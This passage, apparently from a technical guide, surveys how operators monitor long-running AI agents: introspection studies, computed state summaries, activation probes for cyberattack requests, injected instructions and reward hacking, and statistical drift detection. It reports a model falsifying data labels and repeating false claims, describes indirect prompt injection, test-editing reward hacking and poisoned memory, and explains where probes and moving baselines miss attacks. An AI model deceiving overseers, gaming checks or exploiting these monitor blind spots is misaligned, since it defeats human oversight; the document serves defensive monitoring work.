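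Experiments suggest that models have some limited access to their own states. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained on the same records of their behaviour, which suggests some access that an outside observer lacks. The advantage held on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted a pattern representing a concept into a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and asked the model whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported an insertion when there was none.

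Used as a monitor, the model's self-reports would detect one case in five, with very few false alarms. A "yes" would be worth following up, but a "no" would mean very little. Both experiments used older models and artificial tasks, so they don't show how accurate a model would be on a question like "Have your priorities changed since last week?"

Asking the model again isn't an independent check either. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld corrections. Reading the activations directly would be a second source of evidence, but it has its own problems.

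### Springdrift's computed vital signs

A harness can also compute a description of the agent's state without using the model. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) presents a runtime that does this before every cycle of work and adds the resulting text, which Brady calls the "sensorium", to the agent's prompt. The sensorium contains the time and uptime, the source of the current input, the queue length, overdue jobs, planned tasks, the progress of any subagents, and a set of vital signs.

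The vital signs summarise recent performance: success rate, cost trend, recent failures, how often the search for similar past cases finds something, and how new the current input is. The novelty figure uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of keywords two texts share divided by the number of distinct keywords across the two. The figures persist across restarts. If the prompt gets too long, the harness cuts other material first and never drops the sensorium.

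Brady argues for feeding this information back to the agent because it would otherwise have to make a tool call to find out whether anything is wrong. The agent has no reason to make that call until it suspects a problem. During a 23-day deployment with one operator, the agent diagnosed bugs in its own infrastructure and identified an architectural weakness without explicit instructions to do so. Brady did not run a comparison without the sensorium and presents the deployment as an illustration.

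The harness computes the sensorium without calling a model, so no model can invent values at that step. Uptime and queue length come from the running system, but the success rate comes from a narrative log. After each cycle, a model writes a reflection on what worked and what failed, then turns it into log entries. If those entries determine what counts as a success, the success rate is a count of self-reports, and an agent that regularly mistook failure for success would have a high one. Counting successes from test results or exit codes would avoid this for the tasks that have them.

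### Clint: does a regular series mean what its name says?

Clint is a conversational agent whose software gives it scores such as `emotional`, `paradox` and `qualityDecay`. Hunt's self-published study, *Cognitive Dynamics of an Epistemically Constrained Language Model Agent*, covers five months of these scores, from 2,992 conversational turns in 545 sessions. The language model keeps no state between turns, so any continuity comes from the surrounding software.

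Hunt trained a small neural network to predict the next turn's scores from the current ones. Its error was 41.7% lower than a persistence forecast's, which repeats the current value. Hunt concludes that Clint's cognitive state changes in patterns that a model can learn, with the strongest signal in `qualityDecay`, `emotional` and `paradox`.

How much a forecast improves on a baseline depends on which baseline is used. Suppose a score has variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between one turn and the next. The expected squared error is σ² for a forecast that always gives the average, and 2σ²(1 − ρ) for one that repeats the last value. If successive values are unrelated, ρ is 0, and always giving the average has 50% less error than repeating the last value.

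Hunt also reports the errors for the average, so the comparison is easy to make.

| Score | Always guess the average | Repeat the last value | Hunt's network | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `qualityDecay` | 1.089 | 2.336 | 1.104 | −0.005 |
| `emotional` | 0.773 | 1.556 | 0.797 | 0.026 |
| `paradox` | 0.963 | 1.842 | 0.989 | 0.093 |
| `shannon` | 1.017 | 0.852 | 0.659 | 0.537 |
| `entropy_debt` | 0.557 | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.955 |
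| Overall | 0.963 | 1.454 | 0.848 | |

On the three scores highlighted in the study, the network does slightly worse than guessing the average. It does better than that on some other scores, notably `shannon`, a measure of entropy. Overall, it beats guessing the average by about 12%.

A second claim, that Clint's internal dynamics matter more than what the user says, has a similar problem. Hunt's evidence is that another network, given three extra facts about the user's input, such as message length, forecast no better than the first. All three were already among the scores that the first network received, so the second network got no new information. Neither network saw the content of the user's message.

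Even excellent forecasts would not have shown that `emotional` measures anything emotional. `entropy_debt` is very regular because it is a running total, and a running total is easy to predict whatever it adds up. A count of exclamation marks might also follow a pattern over five months, whatever the count was called. Clint's scores kept their structure when the underlying model changed from DeepSeek to GLM-5. Hunt takes this as evidence that the architecture produces the dynamics, but the structure would also persist if the scores mainly reflected how the scoring code works.

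Hunt acknowledges some of this. The study didn't measure whether the scores relate to Clint's behaviour or the quality of its answers, and the same person designed the agent, the scores and the experiment. A better test of `paradox` would give Clint pairs of conversations that differ only in whether they contain a contradiction, and check whether the score rises for contradictions but not for other changes. For `qualityDecay`, people who can't see the score could rate the replies. Operators would then know roughly how much to trust a rise in either score as information about Clint.

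## Reading the model's activations during a run

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, exist even when the agent writes down no reasoning or reports. An operator can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from these numbers whether, for example, a request asks for help with a cyberattack. Running a probe takes very little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. Google already uses probes on Gemini.

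### From activations to an alarm

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually dozens. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activation vector. This vector depends on the token and everything before it, so the vector for the last token of a request can reflect the whole request.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum. If x is the activation vector, w a list of learned weights and b a constant, the score is

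z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

For example, with a vector of three numbers, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), weights (1, 0.5, 1.5) and b = −2, the score z is 0.5 − 0.6 + 3 − 2 = 0.9. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, here about 0.71, and the monitor raises an alarm if that value is above a threshold.

The probe's weights come from labelled examples. To build a probe for cyberattack requests, developers collect requests that experts have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model and save the activations from one layer. They then adjust the probe's weights, leaving the model unchanged, until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. Developers choose the threshold separately. For instance, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets it so that 5% of harmless validation examples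 would trigger an alarm.

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples. If all the harmful ones came from the same website, the probe might detect that site's formatting. New examples from the same website wouldn't expose the error, so a good test uses kinds of text absent from training.

The monitor scores each token of a text and then pools the scores, meaning it combines them into one. The simplest method is averaging, which *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses over the tokens of an answer for its standard probes. Averaging works badly when the part that matters is short. Suppose a text of a thousand tokens contains a malicious instruction of ten tokens that score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the monitor flags any text that averages above 0. The average is −0.89, so the monitor misses the instruction.

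| Length of text | Plain average | Weighted average | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.2 | 9.96 | 10 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.89 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 900,000 tokens | −0.9999 | −0.88 | 10 |

By 1,000 tokens, the plain average has fallen below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to just above −1 wouldn't help with real text, because harmless tokens' scores vary by far more than the tiny difference that remains.

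The weighted average comes from an attention probe, which learns how much each token should count. The table assumes that each malicious token counts a thousand times as much as a harmless one. The malicious tokens then have 91% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 1.1% in a text of 900,000.

Taking the highest ten-token average avoids dilution, but it makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. Suppose that one harmless ten-token window in a million scores above the threshold by chance. About one in 24,000 harmless 50-token texts would then cause a false alarm. If the windows were independent, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of causing one.

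### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (January 2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind met both problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long. To make long test prompts, they surrounded a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

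| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
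| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a prompt | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, plain averaging missed almost every attack in the long prompts, and the attention probe missed seven in eight. They describe the opposite problem, writing that attention weighting causes too many false alarms on long inputs.

Taking the maximum score eliminated the missed attacks but sometimes produced many false positives. One probe, which took the highest-scoring token for each of 20 sets of learned weights, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The linear probe with a moving average also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

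Kramár and colleagues chose the fourth design in the table for further experiments. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest result. Text outside a window can't dilute its average, and a single odd token affects the result less than it would affect a plain maximum. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at max pooling.

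Training on long prompts worked slightly better, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The window design achieved most of the same benefit with short training examples, so it is easier to retrain.

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are very rare. In the main results, Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both have slightly lower errors than the best probes, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues claim in places that their best probes outperform the language models, but "comparable", which they use elsewhere, is a safer description. Comparable performance is still impressive for a monitor that costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run.

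The two kinds of monitor also work well together in a cascade, where the probe has two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those that score above the upper one trigger an alarm, and only those in between go to Flash. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues give two figures for the share of prompts that the lowest-error cascade sends to Flash, 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

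These results cover prompts that people send to a model, and Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether a probe can flag a model's own output partway through a run. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, while Flash missed about 14%. This is a concern for an agent that works for weeks, because harmful behaviour may emerge gradually. Probes also remain weak against attackers who adapt to them.

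### Probes for injected instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email, web page or issue comment, hoping that the agent will follow them. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect these instructions in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in simulated workplaces.

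The probe takes one activation vector per turn, recorded after the model has processed the latest tool result and just before it writes its first token. The label is positive if that tool result contains an injected instruction, whether or not the agent obeys it. The hardest test used only task environments, attacks and system prompts that were absent from the probe's training data.

The measure is AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. Across eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes scored 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions in the activations averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The probe scores are slightly inflated because Dong and colleagues picked the best layer for each model on the same test data they used to score the probes. The best layer varies a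 lot, from layer 2 of 32 in one model to layer 38 of 78 in another, so an operator would have to search for it again for each new model.

Such a probe needs little training data. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 256 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909. With few examples, though, performance rose much faster on the training data than on the hard test, which suggests the probe was partly learning quirks of its training set. The gap narrowed as the training set grew. With the largest set, the probe also reached 0.965 on two other injection benchmarks without retraining.

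In the two models that Dong and colleagues checked, the signal was strongest near the start of the agent's turn and weakened after the model had written its tool call. A harness that reads activations only when it is about to run a tool would therefore get a worse signal than one that reads them a moment earlier.

Agents often obey the injected instruction even when the probe's score is high. A high score therefore indicates that the agent has hostile text in its context, but not whether the agent will act on it. The harness can still use the score to trigger a defence. In difficult AgentDojo settings, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 34.6% to 0% when the harness used the score to decide when to add a short warning to the start of the model's reasoning.

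For the repository agent, such a probe could flag an issue comment that contains hidden commands. It would not have helped with the deletion of `release-2.3`, because the only instructions there came from the maintainer.

### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task, for example by editing a test so that broken code passes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for signs of reward hacking while a model was still writing its answer.

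Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two. Their monitor converts the activations at each token into a set of features, only a few of which are active at once, then compresses these and feeds them to a linear classifier. It averages the resulting probabilities over all tokens and several layers, and raises an alarm if the average is 0.5 or above. They trained the monitor only on the versions fine-tuned purely on ordinary instructions or purely on reward hacking, so none of the mixed versions were in its training data.

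The researchers compared the alarms with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks the monitor catches, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. For models trained on any reward hacking, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The lowest score came from a model with only 5% of such examples in its training data. This may be the most realistic case, since few developers would train a model mostly on cheating.

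The training labels are a weakness of this design. They recorded which fine-tuned version of the model produced each activation, so even an ordinary-looking answer from the reward-hacking version was labelled a hack. The monitor may therefore partly recognise a style of fine-tuning. Its agreement with GPT-4o on individual answers suggests that it also detects reward hacking, although GPT-4o can make mistakes.

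The signal was high early in Llama's reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. An operator who stops reading activations after the first hundred tokens could miss it in Qwen. These results come from single answers with at most 512 tokens of reasoning, so it is unclear how the monitor would perform over an agent's day of work. Averaging over that long would also dilute the signal from a brief hack.

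### Do activations add any information?

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) presents a simple argument, with a short proof, that activations can't reveal anything that isn't already in the text. Let O be everything the model received, including its instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier words. Let A be the activations, and let Y be whatever the operator wants to predict, such as whether the agent will obey an injected instruction.

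1. The model's weights are fixed, and the calculation from O to A contains no random step. Chance enters only when the software picks the next token, and that token then becomes part of O. So A = f(O) for some fixed function f.
2. A monitor of activations applies some rule h to A. Anyone who has O could compute f(O) and apply the same rule, because h(A) = h(f(O)).
3. The best possible monitor of O is therefore at least as good as the best possible monitor of A. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; A | O) = 0, which means that A adds nothing about Y for someone who already knows O.

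When compaction shortened the repository agent's context on day 15, it dropped the maintainer's withdrawal. The activations on day 19 depended only on that day's context, so no probe on them could have recovered the withdrawal.

One reply is that step 3 assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. The number 1,022,117 determines its two prime factors, but someone who is given 1,009 and 1,013 doesn't have to find them. Similarly, a model may compute something from 100,000 tokens of context that a smaller monitor couldn't work out from the same text. Gao accepts this, and says a successful probe shows that information is accessible in the activations, but not that it exists only there.

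The other reply is that operators rarely have all of O. A platform may leave message content out of its traces or cut off long tool results, and a provider may withhold the model's reasoning. In these cases, a probe score can preserve some information about text that the operator never stored. Activations may also change without the text changing. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by adding a random vector, with either a plus or minus sign, to a model's activations. Their monitors could still learn to detect the sign, although the text contained no clue to it.

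The main part of that study, published in October, tests how much the original computation matters in more ordinary conditions. Four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters read a story from a web forum and judged whether its author was in the wrong. A hint in the prompt favoured one answer. The monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Oldfield and colleagues knew whether it had because they had also asked the question without the hint.

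Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that the researchers switched on only after the conversation had ended, so that it worked from the model's stored computations. They trained one monitor on the original run and others on reruns of altered versions of the conversation. All the monitors had to predict what happened in the original run.

| What the monitor worked from | AUROC across the four models |
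|---|---|
| The original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same words, with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same words, packed into one message | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only how strongly the model preferred its answer | 0.92–0.96 |
| The model's own report, without training | 0.64–0.80 |

The monitor of the original run performed best for every model, but its lead over the strongest rerun was at most 0.014. The ordering was the same in a second task, where an agent decided whether to accept a code change that came with an injected instruction.

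The study shows that rerunning the same model on the same words recovers nearly everything the monitor could use. It doesn't compare activations with text, because every rerun also produces activations from that model. The closest comparison with text comes from other recent studies that Oldfield and colleagues cite, in which monitors with access to activations did not consistently beat monitors that had only the text. Gao's audit of probe alarms, covered later, found a gain from activations on two of its benchmarks but no supported gain on AgentDojo.

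The original run mattered more when rewording the question changed the answer the model gave without the hint. All the monitors did worse on these cases, but the one trained on the original run often had a comparatively large lead. The model was probably close to undecided, so small details of the computation could change its answer. Oldfield and colleagues used one-word answers with reasoning switched off, and whether the lead would grow or vanish over a long agent task is unknown.

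In a related test with injected instructions, Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B process transcripts from other models and applied Qwen3-8B's probe to the resulting activations. The probe did about as well as the ones built for the models that had produced the transcripts, as the argument implies, because an injected instruction is in the text, where any competent reader can find it.

The evidence so far favours using probes mainly because they are fast and need little compute, with privileged access adding a small benefit. The transcript test also suggests an option for people who rent a closed model and usually can't obtain its activations. They could run a small open model alongside it, feed it the same transcript and read a probe there. This should work for properties of the text, such as injections, but is much less likely to work for facts about the closed model itself, such as how close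 it was to giving a different answer.

### The cost of reading and storing activations

Reading activations adds very little time or memory to running a model. Gao measured the delay from copying one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model whose forward pass (one run of the calculation through all layers) takes about 26 milliseconds. Copying caused no measurable delay with one request at a time and a 0.067% delay with eight at once. The copied data took up 4 to 41 MiB of memory, depending on the length of the text. These measurements exclude the calculation a probe performs on the copied data, which is small for a linear probe.

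A probe that scores tokens as they arrive doesn't have to keep the old activations. An attention probe needs only a running total of the weighted scores and another of the weights. Kramár and colleagues note that the total work therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text. If a probe uses the maximum score instead, the harness keeps the highest score so far.

Storage becomes expensive if the operator wants to keep the vectors themselves, perhaps to apply a probe that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the repository agent's model has 60 layers, each with 5,000 two-byte numbers per token, or 10 kilobytes per token per layer. Suppose also that the agent takes 1,000 steps a day, each adding 1,000 new tokens. By day 19 it has taken 19,000 steps.

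| What the operator keeps | Total after 19 days |
|---|---|
| One score per step | 76 kB |
| The new text, at four bytes per token | 76 MB |
| One vector per step, from one layer | 190 MB |
| Vectors for all new tokens, from one layer | 190 GB |
| Vectors for all new tokens, from all 60 layers | 11.4 TB |
| Vectors for the full 41,500-token context at each step, from one layer | 7.9 TB |

Storing the whole context's activations again each time the agent adds text is mostly waste. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same when the agent adds text at the end. The harness needs to store a token's activations again only when earlier text changes, as it does after compaction.

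Even researchers with small datasets try to limit storage. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes saving activations from only some layers. For an agent, saving one vector per step is a reasonable compromise. It would support an injection probe like Dong and colleagues', which needs only one position per turn, but it could miss anything that appears only in the middle of a long answer.

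Keeping the text and recomputing the activations later uses even fewer resources. For convenience, Oldfield and colleagues fed the recorded prompts and answers back through the model, and their monitors performed almost identically on the recomputed and live activations. This works only if the operator has kept all of the text, including the system prompt, and still has access to exactly the same model.

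### What happens when the model changes

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. If a developer updates the model but not the probe, the same property may show up as a different pattern of activations. The probe still produces scores, and nothing in them shows that they have become less accurate.

Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) measured how often probes perform worse after a model is updated. He trained linear probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that the model should refuse. He then applied twelve kinds of update to the models and retested the unchanged probes, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. He counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop.

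Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, caused large drops in only 1.9% of cases, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a quantized model gave the worst results. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. No probe fell that low after quantization alone.

The type of probe also mattered. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. Even a modest fall in AUROC can mean many more missed detections at a strict threshold. The median fall for the harmful-request probes was only 0.024, but at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, their median detection rate fell by 10 percentage points.

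In most cases, the updated model still represents the property, but in a slightly different direction. Duan found that new probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance. In a smaller set of experiments, he also realigned the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labelled examples. This repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. Developers can also estimate in advance which probes are most likely to fail and check those first.

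Duan's updates all kept the model's architecture, so each layer of the new model corresponded to the same layer of the old one. An agent that runs for months may move to an entirely different model, whose activation vectors may have a different length. If so, the old probe can't run, and the operator has to train a new one, find the best layer again and set a new threshold.

The trace can help an operator notice when the probe needs checking. If `gen_ai.response.model` changes from `model-x-0901` to a newer version, the harness can run the probe on a stored set of labelled examples before anyone relies on its next score. A provider might fine-tune a model without changing its name, so it makes sense to also run this check on a schedule.

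## Detecting drift and other anomalies over weeks of operation

Suppose the repository agent repeated 13% of its tool calls today, using the same tool with the same arguments. The operator can't tell whether that is a problem without knowing the agent's usual rate. The same applies to a probe score or a token count. She also has to decide how much change to accept, because an agent that learns from its work should behave somewhat differently on day 30 than on day 1.

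### What counts as drift

- **Anomaly:** a measurement that would be rare if the agent were still behaving as it did during the baseline period.
- **Drift:** a lasting change in the agent's behaviour or state away from its baseline.
- **Fault:** something in the agent's state or software that makes it do its job wrongly or break its rules, either now or once certain conditions arise.
- **Legitimate adaptation:** a lasting change that the operator would approve of if she knew about it.

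A program can find anomalies and drift with arithmetic alone. To identify a fault, it also needs a description of what the agent is supposed to do. Only the operator can say whether she wants a change. Published definitions often merge these ideas. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines drift as a "progressive degradation" of behaviour, which excludes harmless drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines memory drift as stored knowledge gradually departing from the truth, so measuring it requires a trusted record of the truth.

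| Case | Anomaly in behaviour? | Drift? | Fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | yes | yes | no |
| Learned shortcut | only if the change is sudden | yes | depends on what the agent now skips |
| Model update | often | often | depends on the new model |
| Dormant poisoned memory | no | only in the stored state | yes |

On day 8, say, the maintainer moves the agent from fixing bugs to writing documentation. The agent now runs few tests and edits many text files, so nearly every signal changes and stays changed, even though nothing is wrong. The operator can avoid a false alarm by recording when the task changed, or by keeping a separate baseline for each kind of task.

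Learned shortcuts are harder to judge, because a good one and a bad one can look identical in telemetry. Suppose the agent discovers that testing only the files it changed takes two minutes instead of twenty, and saves this to its memory. Its tasks become shorter and cheaper. This is an improvement if a server runs the full tests before every merge. Otherwise, the agent has stopped catching some bugs, and the telemetry shows only higher productivity. A learned habit can also be needlessly complicated. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent that learns a convoluted workaround for a simple API call and keeps using it. To tell good habits from bad ones, the operator has to look at results, such as how many bugs reach users.

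A model update may appear as a sudden change in many signals at once, even if the model's name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. After an update, the old baseline describes a different system, even if the new model is better.

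A poisoned memory can leave every behavioural signal unchanged for weeks. Suppose a comment on an issue gets the agent to save a false note on day 5 about where to publish releases, and the next release is on day 33. Until day 33, only the stored state has changed. *DriftGuard* (2026) splits memory drift into action drift, a change in the agent's next decision (a different tool, argument or order of calls), and outcome drift, a later change in security or task results. The note causes neither until the agent uses it. An operator could find it sooner by comparing memory snapshots, or by having a copy of the agent do a practice release with and without the note.

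*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the tool calls that real models make with no memory, neutral memory and biased memory. Even a small share of biased memories could shift the tools' parameters almost as much as the most biased set did. The number of changed memories is therefore a poor guide to how far the parameters will shift.

### Building a baseline

To build a baseline, the operator picks signals that the harness can compute the same way every day. She collects them over a period in which she has checked the agent's work, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each. If she skips the check and the agent was already faulty, the baseline will include the fault as normal behavior.

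Suppose that the daily share of repeated tool calls averaged 10% over fourteen days of an earlier run, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. That mean is an estimate with a standard error of 2/√14, or about 0.5 points (0.27 standard deviations). With only five days of data, the standard error would be 0.45 standard deviations, and any error in the mean would affect every later comparison with it.

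Wang and colleagues' draft requires that baselines can be kept separately for each tenant, agent and model, and that each has a version. It also requires the monitor to check metrics together with behaviour traces, so that a fluctuating number doesn't cause an alarm by itself. Rath uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline, which is convenient but fails if the agent starts to deteriorate almost immediately, as the models in a study by Şenol did (described below).

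Kaplan compares a model with itself, a step that most drift studies skip. Two samples from an unchanged model should differ only by noise, and the size of that noise determines how small a real change the test can detect. Kaplan cites an older study of ChatGPT versions in which outputs from the same version disagreed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, depending on the comparison. Kaplan also creates drift of known strength by fine-tuning and, when a test finds no change, calculates how large a change the test could have missed.

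An operator can estimate an alarm's false-positive rate by replaying healthy runs through it, but a handful of runs isn't enough. If twelve healthy runs trigger no alarms, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 22% per run, at 95% confidence.

### Three detectors

A fixed threshold looks at one reading at a time. If μ is the baseline mean and σ the standard deviation, the detector converts today's reading x into

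z = (x − μ)/σ

and raises an alarm if z reaches, say, 3. With the baseline above, that means 16% repeated calls.

Mahalanobis distance combines several signals and takes account of how they normally vary together. Take tool calls per day and tokens per day, with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and a correlation of ρ. The squared distance from the baseline is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²).

Suppose ρ is 0.8, because a busy day usually raises both signals. On a day when both are two standard deviations above their means, d is 2.1. On a day when tool calls are two standard deviations above and tokens two below, d is 6.3. A three-standard-deviation threshold on either signal would miss both days. But many calls with few tokens is very unusual for this agent, which may be stuck in a loop of short calls.

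For any number of signals, the formula is d² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where x and μ are now lists of readings and means. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of signals varies together. With 43 signals, Σ has 946 distinct entries. Two weeks of daily readings are far too few to estimate them, so a detector with that many signals needs a reading from every step.

Neither detector has any memory of earlier readings. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they amount to a large one:

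S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k).

S starts at 0. Each day, the detector adds that day's z to S and subtracts an allowance, k, so that ordinary fluctuations don't accumulate. If the result is negative, the detector sets S to 0, so that a quiet fortnight doesn't hide a later rise. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which applies the same formula to electricity demand, sets the allowance to half the smallest shift the operator wants to detect. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits shifts of one standard deviation.

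### A slow rise against a fixed and a moving baseline

Suppose the share of repeated tool calls starts at its baseline of 10% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a day, with no noise, over a three-week run. The standard deviation is 2 percentage points, so z rises by 0.1 a day. The cumulative sum has k = 0.5 and an alarm limit of 5.

| Day | Share of repeated calls | z against the fixed baseline | S, fixed baseline | Gap to the mean of the previous seven days, in standard deviations | S, moving baseline |
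|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.6% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 12.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 12 | 12.4% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 14 | 12.8% | 1.4 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 15 | 13.0% | 1.5 | **5.5 (alarm)** | 0.4 | 0 |
| 21 | 14.2% | 2.1 | 13.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Against the fixed baseline, S stays at 0 through day 5 because z hasn't exceeded the allowance. S then grows faster each day and passes 5 on day 15. An alert set at three standard deviations would not fire until day 30, nine days after the run ends.

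The alarm never fires if the baseline is the mean of the previous seven days. That mean equals the value four days ago, so the current value always exceeds it by four days' rise, or 0.8 points. This is 0.4 standard deviations, which is less than the allowance. By day 21 the agent repeats 42% more calls than it did at the start, and S is still 0.

A longer window would catch this rise. Once a 30-day window had filled with rising values, the gap would be 15.5 days' rise, or 1.55 standard deviations, but a slower rise could still go undetected. A moving baseline also absorbs sudden changes. If the share jumps to 12% and stays there, S reaches only about 1.1 before the seven-day mean rises to match. With the fixed baseline, the alarm goes off on the eleventh day after the jump. A jump of three standard deviations would set off either version of the sum within three days.

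Fixed baselines have the opposite problem, because they treat everything the agent learns as drift. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that asked one another questions and stored the answers. Some of the correct answers changed over time. Agents that didn't favour recent answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those questions, which is chance level, so agents in this simulation had to change to stay correct. With a fixed baseline, the monitor raised repeated alarms as the agents learned. With a baseline of the last 200 rounds, it raised few alarms, but it failed to flag a compromised agent that changed its behaviour gradually.

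Helm and colleagues prove that a moving baseline has this weakness, and point out that a cumulative sum doesn't remove it. The proof assumes that normal readings are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, which they acknowledge isn't true even in their own simulation. They also conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker.

Wang and colleagues' draft recommends continuously updating the baseline to keep up with long-term changes in the environment. An operator who does only this could miss the rise in the table. It would be better to run the cumulative sum against a fixed baseline, and to replace that baseline only after somebody has recorded a reason, such as a new task or model, and checked the agent's recent work. A moving baseline can run alongside it to catch sudden changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large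 Language Models* (2026) notes that after such a break, the operator may also have to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them.

### Dubey's test on failing agents

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested detectors like these on 2,823 runs of agents using small Qwen and Llama models or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey describes the data inconsistently, stating in one place that every run was a live agent with real tools and in another that only 770 were.

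After each step, an adapter turns the agent's output into a list of 43 numbers. Of these, 32 summarise the text by counting short character sequences, four describe how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and seven describe the action, including its type, duration and any error. Later versions add eight numbers about behaviour, such as retries and similarity to the original task, and nine about content, such as whether a tool result is valid JSON. The monitor takes well under a millisecond per step and doesn't use a second language model.

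The main detector is an echo-state network, a random recurrent network in which only the final linear layer is trained. It learns from healthy episodes to predict the next step's telemetry. The detector keeps separate cumulative sums of its prediction error for the text, uncertainty and action numbers, and the largest of the three sets off the alarm. Dubey compared this with Mahalanobis distance and several other detectors. Another kind of recurrent network did better than the echo-state network once it also had separate sums, so the separate sums mattered more than the choice of network.

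Dubey injected faults into running episodes to know exactly when each failure began. The table shows the main detector's results across nine datasets, though not every dataset contains every fault.

| Injected fault | Share of episodes detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100% |
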